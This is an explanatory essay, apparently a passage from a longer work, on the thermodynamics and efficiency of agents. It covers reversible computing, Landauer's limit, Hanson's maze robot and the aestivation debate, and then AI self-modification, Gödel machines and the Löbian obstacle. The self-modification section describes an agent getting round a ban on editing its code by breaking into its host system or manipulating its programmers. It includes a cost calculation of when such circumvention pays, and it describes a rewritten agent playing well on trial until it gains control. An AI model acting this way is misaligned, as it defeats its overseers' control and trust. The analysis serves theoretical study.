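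Adiabatic operation means changing the voltage gradually. To deliver the charge CV evenly over a time *t*, the circuit needs a current of CV/*t*. A resistance R turns current squared times R into heat each second, so the heat over the whole time is

(CV/*t*)² × R × *t* = CV² × RC/*t*

Doubling the charging time halves the heat, as long as *t* is much longer than RC. Frank and Knight gave 30 femtofarads and 1 volt as typical for energy-saving chips in 1997. With an assumed resistance of 1,000 ohms, sudden charging wastes 1.5 × 10^-14 joules. Charging over 3 nanoseconds wastes 3 × 10^-16 joules, a fiftieth as much, and charging over 6 nanoseconds wastes half of that. The circuit can return the stored energy to the supply in the same gradual way.

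Returning the energy requires reversible logic. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for designing adiabatic circuits, explains that when a gate in such a circuit erases a bit, it loses the full energy of the signal, which is far more than kT ln 2. The charge has no path back to the supply unless the circuit un-computes the bit. In today's electronics, this loss is a much stronger reason to avoid erasing bits than Landauer's limit.

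### How fast an agent should work

Suppose an operation that lasts a time *t* costs the agent A/*t* in energy and B*t* in delay, both measured in units of utility. The total is

A/*t* + B*t*

Its derivative with respect to *t* is −A/*t*² + B, which is zero when

*t* = √(A/B)

At this speed, the agent loses √(AB) units of utility to energy use and the same amount to delay. If A = 9 and B = 1, the operation should last 3 units of time, and energy use lowers utility by 3. If each unit of delay then lowers utility by four times as much, so that B = 4, the agent should work twice as fast, and energy use lowers utility by 6.

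| Cost of delay per unit of time | Duration | Cost of energy | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (best) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 (unchanged) | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 4 | 1.5 (best) | 6 | 6 | 12 |

An impatient agent therefore rationally uses more energy than it needs to. An engineer who measured only its power consumption might conclude that it had no efficiency drive, although working more slowly would leave it worse off. Adding a fixed amount of energy for erasure, such as kT ln 2, would raise the total equally at every speed and leave the best speed unchanged.

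An agent with no deadline also has a best speed, because each operation occupies hardware while it lasts. If A = 9 and the hardware's shadow price is 1 per unit of time, the calculation is the same as in the first row. Cheaper hardware makes it worthwhile to run more machines, each more slowly. Leakage also adds to B, since transistors let some current through even when idle. Only an agent that lost nothing through delay, hardware use or leakage would always gain by slowing down further.

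When heat limits how many circuits can be packed together, slow reversible circuits can finish a task sooner than fast ordinary ones because more of them fit. A cube with sides twice as long has eight times the volume but only four times the surface through which heat can escape. Above a certain size, an ordinary computer can't use the extra volume without overheating, whereas a reversible one can fill it with working circuits. This advantage applies to large parallel tasks, such as simulating a physical system. Frank and Knight calculated that a reversible machine with a few hundred layers of 1997 circuits could outperform any computer then in existence, but they had not built one.

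### How close hardware has come

The 1997 circuit used 1.5 × 10^-14 joules per signal, about five million times Landauer's limit at room temperature. In 2012 Bérut and colleagues estimated that silicon circuits used about 1,000 times the limit, and cited predictions that the gap would close within a couple of decades. Hanson had cited a forecast that the loss per logic operation would fall below one bit's worth by 2015. In 2014 Jun and colleagues still gave about 1,000 kT as the lowest energy for a switching operation.

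Whole calculations are much further from the limit than single switches. Suppose a processor draws 1,000 watts and does 2 × 10^15 multiplications a second, roughly the figures for a mid-2020s AI chip. Each multiplication then uses 5 × 10^-13 joules, about 170 million times the limit for one bit. This ratio overstates how much energy an ideal machine could save by erasing more carefully, because each multiplication erases many bits and the chip also uses energy to move data around.

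Chips that throw away their signal energy can't reach Landauer's limit and remain reliable. The chance that random thermal motion flips a bit is very roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy of the signal. Ten billion transistors that each switch a billion times a second perform 10^25 operations in about 12 days. To have only one error in that time, they need signals of about 58 kT, which is more than 80 times the limit. A reversible chip can use equally strong signals and recover most of their energy.

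Engineers have found this difficult in practice. Hänninen, Snider and Lent (2014) wrote in *Adiabatic CMOS* (CMOS is the standard technology for computer chips) that recovering energy makes a chip much more complicated and that designers lacked automated tools. *RENESIS* presents such a tool, which converts an ordinary circuit design into any of eight kinds of adiabatic circuit. Because the conversion doesn't always save energy, the tool also compares the energy each design recovers with the extra energy it spends on un-computing.

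The London company Vaire has come closest to a practical chip. Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the company expected to halve the electricity needed for many computations, based on initial tests that nobody had independently verified. Hannah Earley, a Vaire co-founder, told eeNews Europe that the first chip had simple, unoptimised logic, consisting of shift registers and adders. The company had put more effort into the resonator, which moves energy back and forth between the power supply and the logic.

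Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that Vaire's Ice River chip used about 30 per cent less energy in an August 2025 test than a regular chip doing the same computation. The article quotes two engineers outside the company but reports no independent measurement. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, said Vaire was "much closer" than anyone before to a useful reversible chip. Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University called the result exciting but expected such chips to take a long time to become common. He said that adiabatic computing is slow, and that packing more chips together to compensate raises the cost.

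A saving of 30 per cent is small compared with a gap of a thousandfold or more, and an agent might reasonably decline it. For the agent that loses 3 to energy use and 3 to delay, the saving is worth 0.9, so a chip that made each operation take more than 30 per cent longer would leave the agent worse off.

Superconducting circuits may eventually recover more energy. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) analyses a design in which about 29/30 of the energy passes from one clock cycle to the next. The lost 1/30 matters more than it would at room temperature, because the circuits must stay very cold. At 4 kelvin, even a perfect refrigerator would need 74 joules of work to remove each joule of heat.

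### Making and breaking bonds slowly

Omohundro extended the same reasoning from computing to building physical objects. He accepted that taking apart and assembling ordinary solids must create some entropy, but expected atomically precise structures to be an exception. A system that has placed every atom knows where each one is and how they are bonded, so it can predict the forces involved in breaking or making a bond.

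Two atoms that snap together release energy as heat, much as a suddenly charged circuit does. A machine that brought them together slowly could hold them back as they approached and store the energy, which Omohundro compared to regenerative braking. It would also have to stop the atoms from dropping suddenly from one stable arrangement into another with lower energy. He concluded that, in principle, a machine could build or dismantle an object of known structure while losing arbitrarily little energy as heat.

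Most of the possible energy saving comes from the bonds rather than the information. A gram of diamond has about 5 × 10^22 atoms. If the system lacked one bit of information about each atom, erasing that many bits at room temperature would take at least about 140 joules. Pulling all the atoms apart takes about 59,000 joules, which a perfect machine could recover when it bonded them again.

Omohundro illustrated what atomic precision might make possible with two designs by the engineer Eric Drexler. One is a mechanical computer that does a billion calculations a second on 60 nanowatts. That is 6 × 10^-17 joules per calculation, about 20,000 times Landauer's limit for one bit. The other is a manufacturing machine that weighs about a kilogram, draws 1.3 kilowatts and produces a kilogram of goods every hour for about a dollar.

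Drexler objected from the audience that Omohundro was overstating what the manufacturing machine could do. It could make only some kinds of things, he said, "and certainly not reversibly". His objection shows that even a design far beyond present technology would release a good deal of heat, though it doesn't refute the claim that reversible construction is possible in principle. When Omohundro asked how far off such manufacturing was, Drexler estimated "a low number of tens" of years. Nobody had built the machine by 2026.

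An agent that had such a machine might still not want it to work reversibly. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the machine would use 13 cents of electricity for each kilogram it made. If it ran ten times as slowly and wasted a tenth as much energy, the agent would save less than 12 cents per kilogram but would need ten machines to make as much per hour.

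## Energy costs that an acting agent cannot avoid

With Bennett's method, a reversible computer can work out an answer, copy it and undo everything else. An agent that keeps sensing and acting can't always undo its work, because the world changes while the agent computes and the agent is also trying to change the world. In 1992 Hanson found four further energy costs for such an agent, which he measured in bits of entropy that the agent has to push into its surroundings. Pushing out each bit takes at least the energy set by Landauer's limit.

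### A robot in a maze

Hanson's example is a robot on a grid of squares with walls between some of them. Grooves in the floor let it move one square or make a quarter turn without wasting energy. Each of its four rods gives one bit by detecting whether there is a wall on one side.

The first source of unavoidable energy use is the agent's goal. Suppose the walls never move and the robot is looking for food, which for a reversible machine is blank tape where it can write its unwanted bits. It records every measurement until it finds the tape, uses it, and then retraces its steps, undoing each measurement. It ends up knowing that it has eaten but not where. If it was certain to find food, the trip has wasted nothing.

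A robot that wants to leave the maze and stay outside can't undo everything. It can return to the start and reduce its records to the shortest list of directions to the exit, but it can't undo the list without going back into the maze. If the route has ten junctions with two equally likely turnings at each, the list takes up to 10 bits. Similarly, if a bridge has lower entropy than the materials it is made from, the agent has to supply the difference for as long as it wants the bridge. It can recover what it put into the scaffolding by taking the scaffolding down.

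The second unavoidable use of energy arises when the walls sometimes jump to new positions. The robot can no longer undo an old measurement by repeating it, because the rod would now give a different result, so it has to erase the record. The energy this takes, measured in bits, is log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the robot assigns, given everything it now knows, to the wall's having been where the record puts it. If the wall moves by a known law, the robot can work out where it was, and erasing the record takes no energy. If the wall could equally well have been in any of eight places, erasing the record takes 3 bits.

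The robot could run its processor faster to give the walls less time to move, but this would increase friction. Hanson's better solution is to summarise early. Suppose the robot explores a blind alley of 30 squares, which takes 120 bits of measurements. It can undo these measurements as it backs out and leave a one-bit tag at the entrance to mark a dead end. The tag uses less memory than the measurements and is less likely to become false, because many walls can move without opening the alley. In general, an efficient agent should quickly turn what Hanson calls "voluminous ephemeral data" into "concise stable features", and undo the raw observations before the world changes.

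Third, an agent that runs forever in a finite memory must use energy to erase records, because the memory can't hold all the records needed to reverse an endless computation. In Hanson's design, the agent erases one block of memory in each "grand period", after compressing it as far as possible by comparing it with the blocks it keeps. The longer the period, the fewer bits the agent erases per cycle.

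Messaging is the fourth use of energy, but it can require very little. A recipient that has finished with a message can "unsend" it to a sender that still remembers what it sent, so neither has to erase anything. This works if both agents keep copies of their messages and begin and end their grand periods at about the same time. If a message takes longer than a grand period to arrive, or the sender has forgotten it, an agent has to erase it.

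### Why a changing world costs the most

Hanson used rough formulas to compare the costs. As an invented example, suppose that a block holds a million bits, compression halves it, and a grand period lasts 1,024 cycles. Running forever then wastes about 490 bits per cycle, and the agent can choose its design so that friction wastes about the same. If the agent also collects 10,000 bits of features per cycle, and a tenth of them change within a grand period, it wastes 1,000 bits per cycle on out-of-date features, about as much as the other two costs together. If it instead kept a million bits of raw observations per cycle, and half of them went out of date, it would waste 500,000 bits per cycle.

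The agent can use less energy to run forever by lengthening the grand period, but then more features change before the period ends, and the agent can't slow those changes. Hanson therefore suspected that measurement would dominate the energy use of any agent with an ordinary interest in its surroundings. He called his survey preliminary, and nobody knows whether his design for running forever is the best one, so his ranking is a reasoned guess.

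These unavoidable energy requirements matter little on present hardware. At Landauer's limit, erasing 1,000 bits at room temperature takes 3 × 10^-18 joules, while a single multiplication on a mid-2020s AI chip uses more than 100,000 times as much.

### Memory that does not help to predict

Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, found an exact relation between out-of-date information and lost energy. They considered any system, such as a molecule, whose state responds to a changing signal. Its memory is the information that its state carries about the signal's present value. Its predictive information is what the same state carries about the next value. When the signal changes, the average work lost is

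kT ln 2 × (memory − predictive information)

with both quantities in bits. Still and colleagues call the difference "useless nostalgia".

Suppose the signal is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the system's state copies it exactly.

| Chance that the signal stays the same | Memory | Predictive information | Work lost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 90% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.33 kT |
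| 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.69 kT |

Over a whole run, the system also loses energy as it settles after each change, so the total nostalgia sets only a lower limit on the loss. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) starts from this limit and argues that the second law of thermodynamics could itself drive matter towards such efficiency.

The formula for nostalgia counts only information about the signal's present value. If an agent's record of last year's tiger is unrelated to what it senses now, the record adds nothing to the nostalgia, so this result gives the agent no reason to delete it.

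Still and colleagues also assumed that the system doesn't influence the signal, which is false of any agent that acts. Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, removed this assumption. In their model, the agent acts, receives an observation in reply, and turns that observation into its next action in the same physical memory cell. The most work it can extract per round, on average and in units of kT ln 2, is

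H(action | memory) − H(observation | memory)

where H is the uncertainty in bits that remains once the agent consults its memory. An agent therefore gains from observations that it can predict and from actions that it keeps no record of. The reason is the same as for the gas molecule in a box, which yields work when it spreads out from a known half.

In one example, action 0 always brings observation 0, and action 1 brings observation 0 or 1 with equal probability. An agent that picks action 0 about 71 per cent of the time and forgets its choice has 0.87 bits of uncertainty about its action and 0.60 bits about the observation, so it gains 0.27 bits per round. If it remembers its choice, it predicts the observation better, and its uncertainty about the observation falls to 0.29 bits. But it then has no uncertainty about its action, so it loses 0.29 bits per round.

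Fiderer and colleagues proved that when actions do not affect observations, the most efficient agents of any given memory size predict as well as that memory allows and act at random without remembering their actions. When actions do affect observations, predictive agents are generally inefficient. But the agents in the model have no goal except to extract work, and they use ideal processes. For a robot that needs to find an exit, the benefit of remembering its last turn may far outweigh the energy this requires.

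### A proposed minimum for intelligence

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, tried to set a lower limit on the power that any intelligent system needs. Perrier measures intelligence I as a weighted score on a fixed set of tasks, and assumes that the score is at most proportional to the number N of irreversible operations, so that I ≤ αN. Each operation takes at least kT ln 2, and real hardware uses F times as much. Over a time τ this gives

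power / I ≥ F × kT ln 2 / (α × τ)

The inequality follows if the assumption is true, and little else is needed to derive it. Perrier justifies the assumption by arguing that planning merges possible futures and overwrites memory. But Bennett's method shows that a computer can undo most such steps, so a reversible planner might erase little more than its final answer. The score per erased bit could then be very large, and the minimum very small. Perrier gives no value for α, so the theorem doesn't yield a figure in watts. Perrier also acknowledges that it is unclear how widely the approach applies. The energy demands Hanson describes are a better reason to expect some minimum, because they come from the agent's goal and from a changing world and would remain even if thinking itself used no energy.

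Two further theorems are supposed to limit how much intelligence a system can gain per unit of energy, including by changing its own structure. Their proofs don't establish the published formulas. The proofs assume that performance is at most proportional to the complexity of a change, and that energy is at least proportional to it. Dividing performance by energy cancels the complexity and gives back the first theorem. The units in the formulas also don't match, because a quantity per second is added to a pure number.

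### Waiting for a colder universe

An agent can erase more bits with the same energy in colder surroundings. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, asked whether an advanced civilisation should therefore save its energy and wait. As the universe expands, the background radiation will cool from about 3 kelvin to a floor of about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin in some 1.4 trillion years. A joule could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as now. On this estimate, the mass of the Earth could power more computing in the far future than the whole observable universe could today.

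Sandberg and colleagues offered this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens. They suggested that the aliens may be aestivating, or lying dormant, as some animals do through a hot summer. They argued that reversible computing would not remove the reason to wait, because a computer still has to clear memory and correct errors.

Even by their own figures, the full gain is hardly usable. At 10^-30 kelvin, a computer the size of a supercluster of galaxies would take about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from one erased bit. They consider a system at 10^-8 kelvin more realistic. Space will cool to that temperature in about 270 billion years, and the gain would then be about 3 × 10^8.

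The wait would also have to be extremely safe. By the earlier rule for delayed benefits, waiting 270 billion years is worthwhile only if the annual risk of losing everything is below about 7 in 100 billion. Waiting longer for the full gain requires a risk below about 5 in 100 billion, because the extra time lowers the acceptable risk more than the larger reward raises it. Sandberg and colleagues assume that mature civilisations have minimised such risks and leave machines on guard while they sleep.

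Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) replied in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that a civilisation needs negentropy but doesn't have to send its entropy into space. Negentropy is the gap between a system's present entropy and the most it could have. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of memory at any time, whatever the temperature of space.

For example, an agent might have two blocks of metal, one at 400 kelvin and one at 200, each with a heat capacity of 1,000 joules per kelvin. An ideal engine running between them can power a machine that erases bits and puts their entropy into the colder block. By the time both blocks reach 300 kelvin, the agent has erased about 1.2 × 10^25 bits. A colder sky would not have increased this number, because the blocks never exchanged heat with space. All the energy is still in the blocks, and the agent can later use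 the temperature difference between them and the sky.

Bennett and colleagues constructed a model in which waiting is beneficial. It requires a store of energy that can do a great deal of work but absorb almost no entropy, so the entropy can only go into the sky. The real universe is full of matter far from equilibrium that can absorb entropy. A civilisation would have reason to wait only after it had taken control of all accessible matter and brought it to a uniform temperature. Even a civilisation whose own matter was already uniform could enclose some of the cold background radiation in a container and use it as the colder block, as long as there was still matter to build containers from.

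The reply gives an efficient agent a reason to take control of matter early, whereas the original argument gave it a reason to sleep. It gives no reason to compute quickly, since slowing each operation still reduces friction, although below some speed errors accumulate faster than the slowness saves energy. Bennett and colleagues warn that their model treats the background radiation as an infinite heat bath, and that a more realistic cosmology could undermine both arguments. Still, their main point, which needs only the second law, refutes the claim that waiting multiplies all computing by 10^30. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that a civilisation could keep most of its activity in efficient local environments and still send probes that need few resources to nearby stars.

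### What rivals cost each other

Messages take little energy in Hanson's maze because the agents cooperate. Rivals have reason to make observing them take more energy. Omohundro (2010), in *Complexity, Virtualization, and the Future of Cooperation*, lists design choices that suit a system that is alone: a compact body, slow movements, mostly reversible computing, little redundancy and plain encodings. He adds that such a system would be "very vulnerable in conflict", since an attacker could easily find out where everything was and what would happen next.

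Omohundro predicted in the abstract of an earlier talk, *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009), that each side would make its structure and movements so complex that its rivals would have to waste resources sensing and representing them. The rivals then face Hanson's measurement cost in its worst form, because each side deliberately changes what its rivals are measuring before they can undo their records. He called the result "Mutually Assured Distraction".

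Omohundro thought a weaker agent could hold out this way because setting a problem can be much easier than solving it. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Mathematicians have not proved that such problems are hard, and his extension of the idea from number puzzles to the shape and motion of physical bodies is speculative.

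Omohundro's most unusual proposal is "energy encryption", in which an agent stores energy so that only the holder of a key can use it. Mike Linksvayer wrote in *Energy encryption*, a blog post about Omohundro's 2007 summit talk, that the idea "seems impossible". In a comment on the post, Nick Hay described how it might work. The owner divides a hot gas and a cold gas into cubes too small for anyone to test without changing their temperature, then shuffles them reversibly according to a secret key. To an attacker, the store looks like lukewarm gas, which can do no work. The owner can reverse the shuffle, separate hot from cold and run an engine.

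Another commenter reported an objection from the computer scientist Ralph Merkle that an attacker could still collect the hydrogen and fuse it. The objection is serious because fusing hydrogen releases hundreds of millions of times as much energy as cooling it by a hundred degrees. Protecting part of a store can still help its owner to bargain. In an example from the same discussion, the owner can destroy a quarter of its reserves, and the attacker would lose the equivalent of another 5 per cent by fighting. Fighting would leave the attacker with a gain of 70 per cent of the reserves, so the owner can survive by gradually handing over 71 per cent.

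Two agents can each make the best use of their resources and still waste much of what they have between them. Suppose they dispute 100 units, and each gets a share equal to its share of the total spending on the conflict. An agent that spends *x* against a rival's *y* ends up with

100 × *x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*

If the rival spends 25, the agent does best by spending 25 too. Each is then left with 25, but would have had 50 if neither had spent anything. Neither can do better by changing its own spending, and neither has a goal that counts the other's losses.

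If both agents learn to get twice the effect from each unit they spend on conflict, their shares stay the same and each still spends 25. But if only one makes the improvement, both end up spending about 22, and the other is left with 11 instead of 25. Under the break-even rule, each agent should therefore make the improvement. When both do, neither is better off, and they also lose whatever they used to develop it.

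Omohundro expected this waste to push agents towards peace, which they might secure by showing each other their source code with proofs of how it will behave. He also argued that the resources needed for computing can favour cooperation. In his example, two agents get 3 units each in every round if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the rival cooperates at first and then copies the agent's previous move. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent's best reply is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 1 unit more than always cooperating. But the agent needs a 10-bit counter to identify the last round. If storing a bit for one round uses more than 0.0001 units, the counter uses more than it gains, and the agent does better to keep cooperating.

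Copying a rival's last move is not the best strategy against every rival, so Omohundro went too far in concluding that it is dominant. Against a rival that always defects, the copier cooperates in the first round and gets nothing, when defecting would have earned it 1. If two agents begin by defecting, neither gains by being the first to stop.

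## What an efficient agent changes in itself and what it keeps

An agent that adopts a better algorithm, a smaller memory or a slower circuit changes its own structure. To do this well, it needs to know how it works now. Suppose the chess robot spends 70 per cent of its time generating moves and 5 per cent looking up openings. Doubling the speed of move generation saves 35 per cent of its time, while doing the same for opening lookup saves only 2.5 per cent. A robot that had never measured itself might start with opening lookup. Omohundro therefore paired the drive to improve oneself with a drive to model one's own operation.

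Omohundro's second reason for self-modelling was that a rewrite would do lasting harm if it subtly altered the goal. He noted that designers may leave the goal implicit in an algorithm. Future versions of the agent will also rewrite themselves, and they can preserve the goal only if they can tell what it is. He therefore expected the agent to write its goal down as an explicit utility function.

But writing the goal down is a risky change. A chess program might score positions and resign whenever it is a queen behind. It may resign because its goal includes saving time, or because resigning was a crude way of getting to the next game. The program must decide which reason is right to make its goal explicit, and it can check its answer only against its own behaviour.

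### When an agent may not edit its own code

As in the chess robot example, an agent that is not allowed to edit its code can build a second machine or run a better program on top of the old one. It can build a successor without access to its own code, as long as it can write a program and start it somewhere. Arbital's *Convergent strategies of self-modification* lists other ways the agent might change itself, such as breaking into the computer system it runs on, using a robot to operate a programming console, physically altering its hardware, or manipulating its programmers into making the change.

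Omohundro thought that an agent would "devote all of its efforts" to getting round such barriers. The break-even rule gives a weaker result, because a barrier only adds to the resources an improvement uses. An agent with 1,000 units of compute should spend at most about 91 to raise its output by 10 per cent. If the rewrite takes 10 units, the agent should go ahead if getting round the barrier takes another 60, but not if it takes another 100. It should spend up to 500 units to double its output, so a barrier that rules out small improvements may still leave larger ones worthwhile.

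### What the argument predicts

The argument for efficiency makes different predictions about different parts of the agent.

| Part | Prediction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Change | A better one yields more output per unit of compute |
| Data formats | Change | The best format depends on how often the agent uses the data |
| Hardware | Changes when the saving exceeds the resources needed to replace it | New hardware can do the same work with less energy or space |
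| Abilities | Grow or shrink with use | Every ability takes up memory or needs upkeep |
| Subgoals | Change | New information reveals better means to the same end |
| Final goal | Usually stays | A later version with another goal would work for something else |

The last row follows from the agent using its present goal to evaluate the future. If somebody changed the chess robot's goal so that it spent half its time on draughts, it would play half as much chess. That is a loss by its present goal, however much its future self might enjoy draughts.

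Bostrom considered preserving the goal even more fundamental than survival. A software agent can copy itself, move to another machine, exchange memories and download skills, so it may have little reason to preserve any particular body or program. Whether it does depends on how its goal is worded. A robot that values only the games its original program wins has a strong reason to keep that program. If it values wins by any program, it would let a better program take over its hardware, provided it was sure the new program had the same goal.

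Self-improving agents are predicted to lose abilities they don't use. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently. It then has less need to process complex information, and it digests part of its own brain. Evolution fixed this behaviour, without any calculation by the larva, but an efficient agent could have the same reason to lose an ability.

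Suppose an agent settles in one place for 1,000 days, and running its navigation system lowers its utility by 2 units a day, or 2,000 units in total. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent will have to move, and it would lose 50,000 units if it then couldn't navigate, the expected loss from deleting the system is 500 units, so it should delete it. At a 10 per cent chance, the expected loss is 5,000 units, so it should keep the system. An agent that could quickly relearn how to navigate would have less reason to keep the ability.

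Bostrom added that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge or intelligence of its own. Such an agent can therefore become less intelligent by making itself more efficient.

### When to check a rewrite

Some rewrites contain faults. Let G be the gain from a rewrite, *p* the probability of a fault and L the loss if there is one. Without a check, the rewrite is worth

G − *p*L

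A check that takes *c* units of utility and reduces the probability of a fault to *q* makes it worth

G − *c* − *q*L

Suppose the gain is 50 and the chance of a fault is 1 per cent. A check takes 20 units and reduces this chance to 0.1 per cent.

| Loss from a fault | Value unchecked | Value checked | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 29 | Rewrite without checking |
| 3,000 | 20 | 27 | Check, then rewrite |
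| 10,000 | −50 | 20 | Check, then rewrite |
| 40,000 | −350 | −10 | Leave the program alone |

The check is worthwhile only when a fault would lose the agent more than about 2,200 units, so a rational agent makes some changes without checking them. Above 30,000 units, even the checked rewrite does more harm than good on average, and the agent needs a better check or a safer rewrite. Omohundro's prediction that agents will deliberate carefully fits changes that could damage the goal, but not a new layout for the opening library.

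The most serious fault a rewrite can introduce is a change to the agent's goal, because the agent then loses nearly everything it would have achieved. If a rewrite would raise the agent's future output by 1 per cent, it is worth making only if the chance of such a fault is below about 1 per cent. This threshold is the same whether the agent expects to win a thousand games or a billion. But the longer an agent expects to operate, the more thoroughly it should check a rewrite, because a given check uses a smaller share of what it stands to gain.

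With a backup, the new version can restore the old one if it notices that a rewrite has made the program crash or play badly. But it has no reason to do so if the rewrite has changed its goal. Leaving the old version in control while the new one runs on trial is safer. In the third row of the table, a trial that limited the loss to 1,000 would make the unchecked rewrite worth 40, minus the resources used by the trial. This is better than the check if the trial uses less than 20. But a trial may not reveal a changed goal if the new version understands that it is on trial and plays chess well until the old one hands over control.

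### Rewriting only after a proof

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. The machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with the world and a second part that searches for proofs. The proofs use axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its original software, its utility function, what it knows about its environment and the resources that each computation uses.

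The proof searcher produces pairs, each consisting of a proposed rewrite and an attempted proof that making the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is. When a proof succeeds, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proved that such a rewrite is optimal in the sense that its expected utility is higher than that of waiting for an alternative, as long as the axioms are consistent and describe the machine and its environment correctly. If the machine leaves its program alone, it goes on searching and may find a better rewrite later. The expected utility of leaving the program alone already includes that possibility, so a proof that rewriting now is better takes later alternatives into account. This prevents the machine from accepting a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

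The machine doesn't have to calculate either expected utility exactly. It may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the brief time the change takes, even if nobody can calculate the machine's lifetime utility. Because the proof concerns expected utility, a rewrite with a small chance of failure can qualify if the axioms include the relevant probabilities.

In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine spends the first ten years of its 100-year lifetime building faster hardware. By the break-even rule, this is worthwhile if the new hardware makes it more than about 11 per cent more productive. In another example, the fridge is empty at eight in the evening and the shops close at 8:30. The machine has no time to find the best route, but it may be able to prove that it should set off at once. It can then change its plan for the evening and leave everything else for later.

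Schmidhuber's machine can also end up like the sea squirt. If it gets the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible, it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. It can also change its utility function, but only if it proves that the change is better according to the old function.

The demand for proof also excludes useful changes. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some improvements because it can't prove they would help. It will miss many more because it runs out of time. The initial searcher gives each method of proof a share of time that shrinks with the method's length. If a method consists of 20 instructions, each chosen from 50, its share is about 1 in 10^34, so finding a proof that way would take about 10^34 times as long as the method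 needs. Unlike Hutter's algorithm, Schmidhuber's machine can speed up its proof searcher, but only after proving that the speed-up is worthwhile.

For most rewrites, an expected-utility maximiser should therefore accept weaker evidence than a proof. The check in the table leaves a 0.1 per cent chance of a fault and is still good enough when a fault would lose 10,000 units. AI agents that already edit their own code rely on tests.

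### Proving that a successor is safe

Agents that insist on proof face a further difficulty because they need some reason to trust that all their later versions will pursue their goals. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* describes an agent that creates a similar or slightly better version of itself, which then does the same, much as identical tiles cover a floor.

Suppose the chess robot takes an action only after proving from a set of axioms T that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that uses the same axioms but finds proofs faster. The robot can't examine all the successor's actions in advance, and if it could work them out itself, it would have little need for the successor. In their 2013 work on such agents, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff required that an agent be able to trust a successor without predicting its actions.

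The robot therefore needs to prove a general statement: whenever T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe. This looks harmless, because the robot already acts on T's proofs. But by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, T can prove "if T proves X, then X" only when T can prove X anyway. The proof takes five steps:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves X, then X".
2. By a method of Gödel's, one can write a sentence S that is equivalent in T to "if T proves S, then X".
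3. If T proves S, it can also prove that it proves S. From these two together, it proves X. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves X".
4. Combining this with the first step, T proves "if T proves S, then X". This is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
5. T can therefore also prove that it proves S, and X follows.

Now let X be "it is safe to delete the robot's whole program". If T could prove that all its safety proofs were correct, it would also prove X, and likewise that every other action was safe. So the robot faces the Löbian obstacle: it can't prove the general statement unless T is useless as a guide to safety.

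The robot can still use a stronger set of axioms to show that a weaker set is reliable. It could build a successor that relied on the weaker set, but that successor would have to give its own successor an even weaker one, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

The Löbian obstacle matters most for redesigns that make new decisions. If a faster sorting routine gives the same results as the old one, the robot can prove this without trusting any future proofs. A new proof searcher is harder to justify because it will approve later rewrites. Schmidhuber observed that a proof in favour of one rewrite automatically covers the later rewrites it leads to, but the obstacle makes it hard to see how the machine could prove this about rewrites it can't foresee.

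*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. An expected-utility maximiser can give a successor a 99.9 per cent chance of being safe and proceed. But this doesn't show that such an agent will trust its successors, so Demski and colleagues looked for conditions under which it has no reason to change itself.

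Demski and colleagues' first result concerns an agent that chooses one complete policy, which specifies an action for every observation it might make. They assume that the agent's utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For every policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it. The two have equal expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They found this result unsatisfying because an agent that makes every decision at once never has to trust a later version of itself. They also proved a result for an agent that chooses one action at a time, but that proof assumes the agent already has no coordination problems with itself.

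The assumption about behaviour also leaves out all efficiency improvements. Two programs that make the same moves get the same utility in this model, even if one uses a hundred times as much energy. A real agent would gain by replacing the wasteful program. The result therefore supports keeping the goal, but it gives no reason to keep the algorithm.

Demski and colleagues also give a case in which an agent should change how it makes decisions. Someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it chooses each press separately and thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red on the other occasion, red has the higher expected payment. It then presses red both times and gets $5. If it could modify itself to press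 green every time, it would get $10 while keeping the same goal.

### Three ways of valuing the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked when an agent that can change its goal will leave it alone. They found that the answer depends on how the agent evaluates its future. They compared three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
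- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function and assumes that it will keep choosing actions as it does now, whatever it changes in itself.
- A realistic agent also judges the future by its present utility function, but it takes into account that a changed self will act differently.

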